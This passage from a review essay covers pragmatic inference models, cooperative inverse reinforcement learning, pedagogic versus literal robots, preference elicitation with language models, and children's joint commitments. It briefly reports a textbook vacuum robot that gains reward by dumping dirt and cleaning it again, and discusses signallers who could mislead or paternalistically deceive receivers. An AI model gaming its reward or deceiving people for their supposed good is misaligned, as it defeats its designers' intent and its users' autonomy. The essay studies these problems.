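The most informative trials resembled the card example. One set contained a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot. Speakers who wanted the mitt said "blue" only 6% of the time, and those who wanted the green boot said "boot" only 10% of the time, much as the model predicts. Those who wanted the blue boot said "blue" 32% of the time and "boot" 68%. A listener who knew these habits and used Bayes' rule would have chosen the blue boot about 84% of the time on hearing "blue" and 87% on hearing "boot". The real listeners chose it 49% and 46% of the time, so they were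 guessing.

Two further experiments gave a better result for colour words. With a colour word, 64% of listeners in the second experiment and 61% in the third chose the object that RSA favours, close to the 60% in the card example at power 1. With a shape word, only 45% and 37% did. Participants in the third experiment were told that they had to disarm a bomb, which they found more engaging, but it didn't improve their reasoning.

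The model's speaker therefore describes fairly well how people choose words, but its listener is a poor match for how they interpret words in this task. The task is unusual, with a single trial, a fictional partner and nothing to talk about. Sikos and colleagues limit their conclusion to such one-off games on the web, and people may well infer more with a partner they know.

In *How young children integrate information sources to infer the meaning of words*, Bohn, Tessler and colleagues (2021) showed two- to five-year-olds a cartoon speaker, such as a frog, standing between two tables. One table held a familiar object, such as a duck, and the other held one that the child had never seen. The frog asked for an object using a made-up word, such as "wug". It could have said "duck" if it had wanted the duck, so it probably wanted the unfamiliar object.

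The researchers varied the strength of this inference in two ways. They used twelve familiar objects, ranging from a duck to a chess pawn, whose name many young children don't know. They also had one of the two objects appear while the frog was away. Children expect a speaker to talk about what is new to that speaker, so this cue sometimes favoured the unknown object and sometimes the familiar one.

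Two preliminary experiments with 148 children measured how sensitive each age group was to the separate cues. The model used these results to predict what children would do in all 24 combinations, before anyone had tested them. The predictions accounted for 79% of the variation in the choices of 220 other children. Three versions of the model that each ignored one of the cues did far worse. A fourth rival drew two separate inferences and then weighed them against each other. When both models could use all the data, this rival accounted for 78% of the variation and RSA accounted for 87%.

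This is good evidence that children combine these cues roughly according to Bayes' rule, especially since the predictions were made in advance rather than fitted afterwards. It is weaker evidence that children think about what the frog could have said, because the rival model that left out the speaker's informativeness made no use of the new word. A child could do better than that model by following a simple rule that new words go with things that don't have a name yet.

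### When a signal is worth what it changes

The speaker in the card game succeeds if the listener picks the right card, so a word is valuable for what the listener learns from it about the world, whether or not he can use that information. This kind of value doesn't explain the empty glass, because the bartender can already see which glass the customer means. He still has to work out which response would make the gesture worth making.

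Jiang and colleagues therefore measure a signal's relevance as a gain in utility, meaning how much it improves the outcome of what the receiver does next. They give the example of two hunters in a forest. The younger hunter sees a broken stick and thinks nothing of it. When the older hunter points to the same stick, the younger one realises at once that their prey has left a trace. He has observed nothing new about the stick, but he assumes she wouldn't have pointed to it unless it mattered to the hunt.

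To calculate the gain, the signaller has to use two sets of beliefs. She predicts what the receiver will do from his beliefs, because those are what he will act on. She then judges the result by her own:

U(receiver's belief) = Σ P(action | receiver's belief) × EU(action | signaller's belief)

value of the signal = U(belief after the signal) − U(belief before it)

The sum runs over the actions open to the receiver, and EU is the expected utility of each. Jiang and colleagues call this the Smithian value of information, after Adam Smith, who described empathy as imagining yourself in another person's position while keeping your own view of it. For example, you may dread a friend's performance at a talent show because you know he can't sing, even if he is looking forward to it.

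Developmental psychologists call help of this kind paternalistic, and children give it by the age of five. In *What You Want Versus What's Good for You*, Martin, Lin and Olson tested 100 five-year-olds. When someone asked for chocolate that would make them sick, the children gave them fruit snacks instead. They did not override the request when the alternative was carrots, so they still gave some weight to what the person wanted.

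Jiang and colleagues tested the idea in a version of the Wumpus world, a classic exercise in AI. A hunter has one arrow and must shoot a monster, the Wumpus, which is in one of three places. His sense of smell is unreliable. He notices a stench 85% of the time on squares near the Wumpus and 15% of the time on other squares. He earns 100 points for a hit and loses 100 for a miss, and every step lowers his score. A guide can see everything, but she can only choose whether to point to a stench the hunter has already smelled.

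To take an example with invented numbers, suppose the Wumpus is above the hunter, who is equally likely to shoot up or right. The guide expects him to score 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0. If her pointing would make him shoot up 80% of the time, his expected score becomes 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60, so pointing is worth 60 points. In the model, the guide is more likely to choose signals with higher value. The hunter knows this and infers from the signal where the Wumpus must be.

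The researchers ran 100 games for each of three hunters at each of five per-step penalties. One hunter ignored the guide, and another treated her pointing as a second whiff of the same stench. The third reasoned about why she had pointed, and he scored significantly higher overall than the one who counted the stench twice. So inferring her intention helped more than just giving the evidence extra weight.

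Jiang and colleagues also say that the advantage disappears when the penalty per step is very small or very large, because the guide can't help much in either case. The three hunters didn't differ significantly at those extremes, but a direct test found no significant effect of the penalty on the advantage (p = 0.407), so this result is only suggestive. Since the guide and the hunter are programs built on the same assumptions, the experiment shows that the inference is useful to agents who share it, but not that people make it.

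*Overloaded Communication as Paternalistic Helping* generalises the approach in a model called Paternalistic Communication, which combines RSA with a full model of an agent with a theory of mind. A signal's meaning then depends on common ground and on the value of each possible action. For instance, a token on a box can mean "open" or "avoid".

In a small example, two partners are faced with three boxes. A prize is worth 1 point and a nasty surprise takes away 1, and both partners know how many of each there are. One partner knows which box holds what and has a single token to place.

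- With two prizes, one nasty surprise and a receiver who must open two boxes, he can expect 0.67 points without help. A token that means "open" raises this to 1. A token on the bad box that means "avoid" raises it to 2.
- With one prize, two nasty surprises and a receiver who must open one box, he can expect −0.33 points without help. A token that means "avoid" raises this to 0, and one that means "open" raises it to 1.

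A receiver who assumes his partner is using her only token helpfully will avoid the marked box in the first game and open it in the second. The partners need no agreed code, as long as both can see what the situation requires.

The glass example differs from these cases because the customer points for his own benefit, whereas the guide points to inform the hunter, for the hunter's benefit. A value that counted only the bartender's welfare would not explain the customer's gesture. The calculation also covers requests if both partners care about the same outcome, or if the receiver is willing to count the signaller's wishes as his own.

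Stacy, Zhao and colleagues extend this reasoning in *Intuitive Signaling Through an "Imagined We"* by treating signalling as something two agents do as if they were one, so that their joint plan narrows what a signal can mean. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) extend it to an assistant that infers a person's goal from ambiguous instructions. Similar methods can infer what people value.

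### What the inference depends on

A pragmatic listener has to know what else the speaker could have said. Suppose the speaker in the card game may also use full names such as "four of clubs". The bare word "clubs" is then a strange choice for either card, and at power 4 the listener's confidence in the four of clubs drops from 0.89 to 0.65. If instead the speaker doesn't know the word "six", "clubs" is the only true word she has for the six of clubs. The listener then favours the six, giving it 0.67 and the four of clubs 0.33, at any power. Children's inferences similarly depend on alternatives. A child who doesn't know the word "pawn" learns little from the frog not using it, and Bohn and colleagues' model needed information about individual words to predict the children's choices well.

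Outside the laboratory, listeners don't have a list of alternatives, and people find some words more natural than others. In Sikos and colleagues' first experiment, speakers used the shape word 70% of the time when shape and colour were equally informative. A listener who expects an even split will misjudge such a speaker.

The modeller also chooses how many rounds of reasoning to include. The speaker could anticipate the pragmatic listener, who could anticipate this speaker, and so on. One more round raises the listener's probability for the four of clubs from 0.60 to 0.64 at power 1, and from 0.89 to more than 0.999 at power 4. But a single round at a power of about 1.3 also gives 0.64, so we can't tell from a listener's confidence in one answer how many rounds he used.

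Group averages hide even more, because listeners who reason differently can produce the same average. If 28% of listeners reasoned perfectly and the rest tossed a coin, 64% of the group would choose the favoured object. Sikos and colleagues found that same percentage for colour words in their second experiment. In their 2022 study, Bohn and colleagues note that Franke and Degen's earlier work on adults' inferences fitted best with the assumption that people reason to different depths. They then tested 60 children individually on separate tasks and predicted how each child would behave when the cues were combined. The model's predictions were right on most trials, though random guesses between the two objects would be right about half the time.

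Deeper reasoning takes machines more computing time. Jiang and colleagues had to solve the hunter's planning problem repeatedly within the reasoning about the guide, so their world has only three places for a Wumpus.

The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the speaker is trying to help. As *Great ape communication as contextual social inference* explains, this assumption lets a receiver go beyond the literal meaning of the words, but it also lets a speaker mislead him. At the card table, a speaker who wanted the listener to lose could mean the six and say "clubs". Her statement would be true, but a trusting listener would give the wrong card a probability of 60% or more.

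*Attention to Entropic Communication* (2023) analyses speakers who are honest but whose interests differ from the receiver's. Such speakers can still influence what the receiver does by choosing the topic. If the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, the speaker would rather say nothing. The choice of topic also gives the receiver a clue to what the speaker wants, so a careful receiver would try to infer the speaker's goodwill instead of assuming it.

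A well-meaning signaller can still mislead a receiver. In the Wumpus game, the hunter assumes that the guide knows where the monster is, so if she were mistaken, her pointing would make him more confident of the wrong answer. The Smithian value also measures only how good the outcome is in the signaller's judgement, with no term for honesty. The guide can't lie, because she can only point to a stench that the hunter has smelled, but a signaller with a richer vocabulary could deceive a receiver for his own good and still score well. *Paternalistic lies* (2018) reports seven studies with 2,260 participants, who appreciated lies that plainly benefited them but penalised those that rested on the liar's guess about what was best for them. They doubted that the liar meant well, felt that the lie violated their autonomy, and thought that the liar had misjudged what they wanted.

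## Communicating goals and values to a machine

In the Wumpus game, the hunter knows what he wants and only needs to find out where the monster is. A robot in someone's home may not even know what the person wants. Its designers can program a goal into it, but they easily get it wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns a reward for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again.

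The machine could instead learn the goal by watching people. Inverse reinforcement learning is a form of inverse planning that infers someone's reward function (a rule that scores outcomes) from what she does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in it. First, a robot that copied its user's reward function would want coffee for itself in the morning, which is easy to fix by rewarding the robot when the user gets her coffee. The second flaw is harder to fix. The method assumes people act efficiently, as if nobody were learning from them, but making coffee quickly is a poor way to teach someone how to make it. A teacher would also point out where the spare coffee is and what happens if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

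### A shared reward that only the person knows

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) treats the problem as a game between a person and a robot. The game specifies the possible states of the world, what each player can do, and how their actions change the world. At each step both players receive the same reward, R(state, person's action, robot's action; θ), where θ stands for what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ.

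Although the rules don't reward teaching or learning directly, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, because a better-informed robot earns more for both of them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

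Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly better. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. A robot that expects her to act this way learns only that θ is below 0.5, so it makes 90 staples, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00, but the robot concludes that she likes both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items, but the robot's items are worth 4.1 more.

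Making one of each brings in 1 + 50 = 51, and making two staples brings in 92 × (1 − θ). One of each is best when θ is between 41/92, or about 0.446, and, by symmetry, about 0.554. Someone working alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

So the best way to act and the best way to teach can differ, even when the robot expects efficient behaviour. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after efficient ones. No people took part, and the optimal strategies assume that the two players can coordinate perfectly in advance, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic.

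### Doing and showing

Children adapt their demonstrations to what a learner knows. *Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn* (Gweon, Fan and Kim, 2023) describes an experiment with a toy that had 20 buttons, only three of which played music. When the learner knew nothing about the toy, children pressed all 20 buttons, since pressing only the three might have suggested that every button worked. When the learner already knew that only a few buttons worked, children pressed just those three.

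In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues tested adults on tasks closer to those a robot would face. In the second of two experiments, 58 people moved across a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points per step. The participants all knew which colours were safe. Half of them just had to do the task, while the others also had to show a partner which colours were safe, and the partner's points would be added to their own.

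People who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while those who were showing it went out of their way to visit different safe colours. The showing group also returned to tiles they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the other group. Both groups scored about the same, because extra steps on safe tiles didn't lose points. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which assumes that nobody is teaching, learned the rewards better from the showing group.

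In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) then showed these demonstrations to human observers, who judged which colours were safe. The odds of a correct judgement were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been showing the task. Telling observers that the demonstrator was communicating multiplied the odds by only 1.14. Most of the benefit therefore came from the demonstrator's behaviour rather than from the observers' knowledge that it was meant to teach.

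### A robot that expects a teacher

Could a robot gain more by expecting its user to teach? Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, built one that does, much as the pragmatic listener in the rational speech act model expects a helpful speaker. The robot assumes that the person chooses actions according to

P(action | θ) ∝ exp(β × Q)

Here Q is the best result the team can expect if she takes that action, and β measures how consistently she picks good actions. Q accounts for what the robot will learn from the action and do next, so an action can be valuable because it is informative. The robot uses these probabilities in Bayes' rule to update its belief about θ. Because an action's value and the robot's interpretation of it depend on each other, the researchers work backwards from the end of the task to find a pair of strategies in which the value and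 the interpretation are consistent.

In one simulation, a cook wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. She then waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that takes her actions literally fails to work out what she wants. A pragmatic robot infers that she would have added the spinach if she wanted salad, and helps her make soup. With four possible recipes and a fairly consistent cook (β = 5), the cook and pragmatic robot made the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% under standard inverse reinforcement learning. With an erratic cook (β = 1), the figures were 29% and 24%.

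These figures show what the robot can gain if its assumptions are right, because the simulated cook behaves exactly as the robot expects. Even then, several conventions can work equally well. Pressing a blue button could mean "fetch the blue object" or "fetch the red one". Either meaning works if both partners use it, but the mathematics doesn't determine which they should choose. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later presented a much faster way to solve such games. The simulated person also taught the robot in the paper's larger problems.

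### When the person isn't teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when a robot is wrong about its user. They call a person literal if she simply pursues her goal, and pedagogic if she chooses her actions to teach. They label a robot literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it assumes its user to be.

For example, a robot that knows it may use the pavement could watch a person to find out whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, but a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

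Suppose the robot initially thinks the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and then sees the person take the pavement. The literal robot puts the probability that the grass is allowed at (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3. The pedagogic robot puts it at 0, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. If the person was just walking somewhere, her choice may have meant nothing, but the pedagogic robot is now certain that the grass is forbidden.

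Some invented payoffs illustrate the effect of the mistake. Crossing the grass earns 30 points if it is allowed and loses 10 if it isn't, and going round earns nothing. After seeing the person on the pavement, the literal robot expects 1/3 × 30 − 2/3 × 10 = 3.3 points from crossing, so it crosses. The pedagogic robot goes round. Both cross if they have seen her on the grass. The table gives the average score when crossing is allowed half the time.

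| Robot | Person is teaching | Person is just walking |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | 15 | 7.5 |
| Literal | 10 | 10 |

Milli and Dragan prove that in any game where person and robot share a payoff, no other pairing does worse than a pedagogic robot with a person who isn't teaching. The proof assumes that each robot responds as well as possible to the person it expects, and that the literal robot does at least as well with a person who is teaching as with one who isn't.

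This makes the literal robot the safer choice, but its average score is not always higher. In the grass example, the pedagogic robot scores higher on average if the chance that the person is teaching is more than one in three. The practical case against the pedagogic robot therefore depends on how people behave.

To find out, Milli and Dragan gave both robots the coloured-tile demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected. As expected, the pedagogic robot did worse than the literal robot with people who were only doing the task, but it also did no better with people who were trying to teach. One reason is that the model of teaching was the better description of only 70% of the would-be teachers. But in a simulation of that mixture, the pedagogic robot still got 90% of its inferences right, enough to beat the literal robot, so the real teachers must have departed from the model in other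 ways too. A model that mixed teaching and doing predicted people's actions much better, but it did not help the robot infer the rewards.

This is a serious objection to building a fixed theory of teaching into a robot, though it rests on one small data set from an artificial task. The literal robot also learned more from people who tried to teach it, so the objection doesn't apply to human teaching itself. Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler robots may be better if people find them easier to teach.

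### Scouts that explain what they think you want

It is hard to teach a robot without knowing what it has understood so far. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which robots give the user this information. The user plays a commander who sends three robot scouts across an unknown map to its far corner. On the way, the scouts pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources. The commander knows how much each goal matters, as percentages that total 100. The scouts start with an estimate of 25% for each.

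In every round, each scout proposes a route, and the commander accepts or rejects it. The scouts propose the routes that seem best given their current estimate of her values, rather than the ones whose acceptance or rejection would teach them the most, so the proposals also reveal what the scouts currently believe.

The scouts learn from her answers in two steps. First, they give more weight to the goals served by the routes she accepted. Then they compare her answers with the other combinations of yes and no she could have given, and adjust their estimate further, assuming she chose the combination that would bring it closest to the truth.

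The experiment compared three groups of 45 students. One group saw only the proposals. Another also received a one-sentence reason for each, for example that the route was among the best for saving time. The third received a fuller explanation covering the costs of the plan and the scouts' changing estimate of the commander's values.

Yuan and colleagues compared how the scouts' estimates and the true values ranked the goals, using a coefficient that runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The coefficient was 0.2 in the proposal-only group, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. Without ties, 0.5 means the scouts put about three-quarters of the pairs of goals in the right order. Brief and full explanations did not differ significantly, but both beat proposals alone from a quarter of the way through the game.

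Every other round, the participants also estimated the values the scouts were using. Those who saw only proposals got no better at this over the game. Full explanations helped more than brief ones, though games with full explanations lasted about 32 minutes on average, compared with about 22. The three groups did not differ in how much they trusted the scouts, perhaps because the scouts always reached the destination.

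The experiment is good evidence that when robots explain their plans, people understand them better and teach them more effectively. It doesn't settle Milli and Dragan's question. The scouts' second learning step assumes that the user is teaching, but the scouts learned in the same way in all three groups, so the comparison doesn't test whether that assumption helped. The participants also received their values as a list of percentages and only had to apply them, whereas people outside a game may be unsure what they want or unable to put numbers on it. "Bidirectional" has a limited meaning here, since the scouts learn the user's values and the user learns what the scouts believe, but the values stay fixed.

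### Preferences in conversation

A language model can ask people what they want, and they can answer in their own words. But *Show or Tell?* found that, in a teaching game, differences in how teacher and learner perceived the situation hurt teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, although demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information. Gweon and colleagues warn that this weakness of language matters for machines, because they don't automatically share human concepts.

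*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) tests how well models discover preferences that a user hasn't stated. An assistant has to answer a question on a topic such as pet ownership or personal finance for a user with one to three hidden preferences. It may ask the user one question per turn, and after each turn a judge checks whether the assistant's answer would satisfy all the preferences. With more hidden preferences, success generally fell and conversations grew longer. The task is easier than it would be in real life because the user has a ready-made list of preferences and always answers truthfully.

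Other researchers involve the people whose preferences are being modelled. *From Weights to Words* (2026) puts a model's inferences about someone's preferences into plain-language summaries that the person can correct. These resemble the scouts' explanations, but they describe the user's own preferences. The study tested the approach with 450 participants on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, checking the model against choices it had not seen and asking participants to judge its summaries. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants talk to four models side by side, including one fine-tuned on their own earlier preferences. They rank the models once by how much they like them and once by how well each seems to know their preferences, so the study can distinguish pleasing someone from appearing to know them.

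Robot studies have done less testing with people. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) proposes robots that use language models to learn household preferences while respecting physical limits. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), people described how fast a robot should move and how close it should come to them, and language models turned their remarks into rules and numerical settings. The participants rated the rules and explanations positively, but the robot never drove with those settings during the study, so people might still dislike how it behaves when it follows the rules.

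Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, want the human to adapt as well as the machine, by changing habits and ways of communicating. In their navigation task, one partner sees the whole map and guides another who sees only the nearby squares. The pair reached the goal in 85.5% of runs when both sides could adapt, compared with 70.3% when only the machine could. But the "human" was a neural network that the researchers trained together with the machine, adding some random errors to make it more lifelike. The two-way system also had a separate instructor program that guided the simulated human, which the comparison system lacked, so two-way adaptation may not account for the whole difference.

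## What makes acting together different from acting side by side

When two friends go for a walk together, the goal belongs to both of them, whereas a robot that works out what its user wants is still pursuing a goal that began with somebody else. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert shows what sharing a goal involves by comparing two friends with two strangers who happen to walk down the same street side by side, at the same pace. Each stranger notices the other and avoids bumping into her, but if one turns into a side street, the other has no reason to complain. The friends may move in exactly the same way, but if one turns off without a word, the other can fairly ask what she is doing.

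The movements are the same, so the difference must lie in the friends' minds or in something that has happened between them. Philosophers disagree about which.

### Three accounts of a shared intention

When two friends intend to walk to the park together, whatever they share has to exist in their two separate minds, because there is no third mind to hold the intention.

The philosopher Michael Bratman builds a shared intention out of ordinary individual ones. Satne and Salice (2020), in *Shared Intentionality and the Cooperative Evolutionary Hypothesis*, list six conditions from his account. For the walk, they come to roughly this:

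- Each friend intends that the two of them walk to the park.
- Each intends this to happen partly because the other intends it too, so neither is dragging the other along.
- Each intends that their more detailed plans fit together.
- Each responds to what the other does on the way.
- Each is committed to helping the other do her part.
- All of this is common knowledge between them.

The detailed plans have to fit together, but they needn't be the same. One friend may want exercise and the other company, as long as they take the same route.

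John Searle thought that no collection of intentions of the form "I intend" adds up to a shared one. In his account, when two friends walk to the park together, each has a we-intention, which has the form "we intend to walk to the park" and doesn't break down into anything simpler. A we-intention exists in one person's head, so his account doesn't require a group mind. But this also means somebody can have one by mistake. If a man believes he is out walking with the woman beside him, but she hasn't noticed him, he has a we-intention even though they aren't walking together.

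Gilbert's account starts from the right to complain. *Communicative eye contact signals a commitment to cooperate for young children* describes her view that people create a joint commitment when each expresses readiness to be jointly committed and this is common knowledge between them. They can do this without words, and the resulting obligation isn't necessarily moral. This explains why one friend has the right to rebuke the other for wandering off. Bratman's conditions explain it less well, because two people could intend to help each other all the way to the park without either owing the other anything. But Gilbert's account gives psychologists less guidance on which mental states to look for in each person.

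Tomasello's theory of shared intentionality borrows from all three. Shared intentionality is the capacity and motivation to share goals, attention and other mental states with a partner as a "we". You and I form what he calls a joint agency when I aim to do something together with you, you aim to do it together with me, and we both know each other's goals as part of our common ground. Each partner then has a role and a point of view that goes with it. Because either may be tempted to drop out, partners often begin with a joint commitment, which can be as short as "Shall we?" and "Sure". The commitment entitles each to object if the other leaves or keeps more than a fair share of the results.

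### Joint attention and the regress

Partners who share a goal also have to attend to the things that matter for it. Joint attention means that two agents attend to the same thing while both know that they do so together. Two people at a bus stop may each happen to watch a cyclist wobble, and their attention becomes joint when they catch each other's eye and wince. This definition is common, but Siposova and Carpenter (2019), in *A new look at joint attention and common knowledge*, find surprisingly little agreement on what joint attention is, or what makes it joint, after more than 40 years of research.

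The difficulty is in the words "know that they do so together". Suppose Ana and Ben both see a heron on their walk. As with the library guards who spied on each other through the shelves, it isn't enough for each to know that the other has seen it. We can add levels, as in "I know that you know that I know", but there is no natural place to stop, and a one-year-old presumably can't manage even three or four.

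One way to stop the regress is to use a self-referring statement like the one about Ken and Maggy's meeting. Another is to look at the situation instead of the thoughts. If Ana and Ben stand next to each other looking at the heron, what they can see gives them grounds for any level someone might ask about, without their having to work it out in advance.

Carpenter (2009), in *Just How Joint Is Joint Action in Infancy?*, considers it reasonable to accept joint attention in place of common knowledge in simple joint actions. Memory of a shared experience can also take the place of common knowledge. In an experiment she describes, an adult asked 14-month-olds for one of three objects without making clear which one she meant. The infants worked it out from what they and that adult had previously done together with each object. Control conditions showed that they weren't relying only on what they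 themselves knew or only on what the adult knew.

Communication is another shortcut. If Ana nudges Ben and nods towards the heron, and he smiles back, they both know that they have both seen it. Carpenter thinks people need a signal like this to be sure they are acting jointly, though a meaningful look is enough.

These proposals explain how people can reach openness without endless reasoning, but theorists still disagree about which mental abilities this requires. Tomasello holds that people have a fully recursive ability and fall back on it when their common ground is in doubt. Planer (2023), in *Cooperative Breeding and the Evolutionary Origins of Shared Intentionality*, thinks a lesser ability, which he calls reflexive metacognition, may be enough. On his view, Ana has to be able to think about Ben's thoughts about her own thoughts, but she doesn't have to be able to repeat the step indefinitely.

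### When a partner stops

To infer whether a toddler has a joint goal, a psychologist can interrupt the activity and watch what the child does. A child who wants only the toy should try to get it alone, while one who sees the task as something "we" are doing should try to bring the partner back.

Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006), in *Cooperative activities in young children and chimpanzees*, tested 16 children aged 18 months and 16 aged 24 months. Each child worked with an adult on four tasks that needed two people. In one, a player had to push up a cylinder and hold it there while the other reached in for a toy. In another, the two held opposite sides of a small trampoline and bounced a wooden block on it. In some rounds, the adult suddenly stopped for 15 seconds and looked at the child without responding.

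The researchers then ran nearly the same tasks with three young chimpanzees raised by humans. The chimpanzees' partner was a caretaker they saw every day, and in the problem-solving tasks they worked for food because toys didn't motivate them. The table shows what the children and chimpanzees mainly did during the interruptions, as an average percentage for each group.

| Main response | Children, 18 months | Children, 24 months | Chimpanzees |
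|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to re-engage the partner | 22% | 38% | 0% |
| Waited, ready to continue | 26% | 22% | 13% |
| Tried to do it alone | 29% | 22% | 54% |
| Lost interest in the task | 23% | 17% | 33% |

Children tried to win the partner back as their main response in well under half of the interruptions, and the two ages did not differ statistically significantly. But they often signalled briefly while doing something else, such as by pointing at the apparatus, pushing it towards the adult or telling him to lift it. They made such signals in 60% of the interruptions at 18 months and 64% at 24 months, and every child did so at least once. The three chimpanzees never did in 22 interruptions, although they had asked people for help with containers in other studies.

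Three chimpanzees are too few to show what the species can do. These three had no interest in the trampoline, so the researchers had no trampoline game to interrupt. They also couldn't reliably code where the chimpanzees looked, and may have missed subtler signals.

The children's behaviour also has a simpler explanation. They may have seen the adult as a "social tool", a part of the apparatus that had stopped working and needed a push. Warneken and colleagues admit they can't fully exclude this, but point out that 30 of the 32 children put the toy back into the apparatus at least once after getting it out, so the children seem to have enjoyed the activity for its own sake.

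Satne and Salice reply that this finding doesn't fit Bratman's account, on which Tomasello's group relies. If we intend to get the toy out together, our shared intention is fulfilled once we have done so. It is plausible that the children's goal was to play the game with the adult rather than to have the toy, but this would mean inferring the goal from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Satne and Salice also object that Bratman's conditions require children under two to think a great deal about other people's thoughts.

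### When children begin to feel committed

If the adult is only a tool, children shouldn't care about the adult in a game they can play alone. Gräfenhain, Behne and colleagues, in *Young Children's Understanding of Joint Commitments*, used such games with 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds. In one, pressing two levers made toy rabbits hop up inside a box. With some children, the adult proposed playing together and waited for them to agree. With others, she came over after they had started and played alongside them. In both cases, she then stopped playing.

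When their play partner stopped playing, most three-year-olds who had agreed to play together waited for her or tried to bring her back. Those who had made no agreement mostly carried on alone. Two-year-olds often waited or tried to bring her back whether or not there had been an agreement. Carpenter suggests that they may think anyone who sits beside them and plays with the same toy is playing with them, or that they may simply like company.

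The adult had also played more responsively with the children who had agreed, so the agreement may not have caused the difference. In a second study, with three- and four-year-olds, she played the same way with everyone, and only the invitation and its acceptance differed. An assistant across the room then started a more attractive game and tried to lure the child over. Children who had made an agreement were more likely to acknowledge that they were leaving, for example by handing the adult their tool or telling her they wanted to go. This is harder to explain by the child's own wishes, because a child leaving for a better game no longer needs anything from her partner.

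A commitment can also require someone to keep working after she has got what she wanted. Hamann, Warneken and Tomasello (2012), in *Children's Developing Commitments to Joint Goals*, had 48 children aged two and a half or three and a half work in pairs on an apparatus that gave one child her reward early. The other child would get hers only if the first kept helping. The older children helped eagerly, but less readily when the two had not been collaborating. The younger children did not help eagerly, although a second study confirmed that they understood how the task worked.

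Other experiments also point to age three. *Three-year-olds' understanding of the consequences of joint commitments* (Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2013) found that children who had agreed to do a puzzle with a puppet were more likely to wait for the puppet, help it and take over its role than children who were each doing their own puzzle. Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2019) report that three-year-olds, unlike two-year-olds, are more likely to divide rewards fairly when they have earned them together. They find no reliable signs that children under about three feel bound by a collaboration.

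Warneken and colleagues had assumed that a joint goal implies a commitment to it. Later results suggest that the two develop separately. At 18 months, children can coordinate with a partner and want him to continue, which is some of what Bratman describes. The sense that partners owe each other something, which is central to Gilbert's account, appears only about a year and a half later. Two-year-olds may still have some sense of obligation and apply it too widely, since they treated an uninvited adult much like a partner.

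### Taking a risk together

In these experiments the child has already started the activity. Deciding to start is often harder, because a person who relies on a partner can end up with nothing if the partner doesn't come. Philosophers and economists study this decision with the stag hunt, a game that goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Each of two hunters can catch a hare alone or join the other in hunting a stag. The stag is worth more, but a hunter who goes after it alone catches nothing.

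If the stag is worth s to a hunter, the hare is worth h, and p is the chance that the partner comes, then going for the stag is the better bet when

p × s > h, or p > h / s

Suppose a share of the stag is worth 10. If the hare is worth 1, a hunter should go for the stag whenever her partner is more than 10% likely to come. If the hare is worth 6, she needs to be more than 60% sure. Her partner faces the same choice, so his decision depends on how likely he thinks she is to come, which depends on what she expects of him. The regress therefore affects what the hunters do, and communication is a simple way to end it.

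In *Coordination Strategies of Chimpanzees and Human Children in a Stag Hunt Game*, Duguid, Wyman and colleagues (2014) first gave 20 pairs of four-year-olds an easy version of the game. While each child was collecting rice puffs, a noisy box of gummy bears appeared at the other end of the room for 15 seconds. To get the gummy bears, both children had to pull on the box at the same time, and a child who left her rice puffs couldn't go back to them. The pairs coordinated on the gummy bears in 95.0% of trials when they could see each other from their starting places, and in 96.7% when a curtain hung between them.

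Children rarely spoke to their partner before leaving the rice puffs, doing so in only 7.5% of cases without the curtain and 4.2% with it. Chimpanzees had done about as well in a similar game, coordinating in 91% of trials, according to Duguid and colleagues, citing Bullinger, Wyman and colleagues (2011), *Coordination of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) in a Stag Hunt Game*. Both species could coordinate by having one partner go first and the other follow, since the first lost very little if nobody came. The children may also have realised from the box's loud ticking that they both knew about it.

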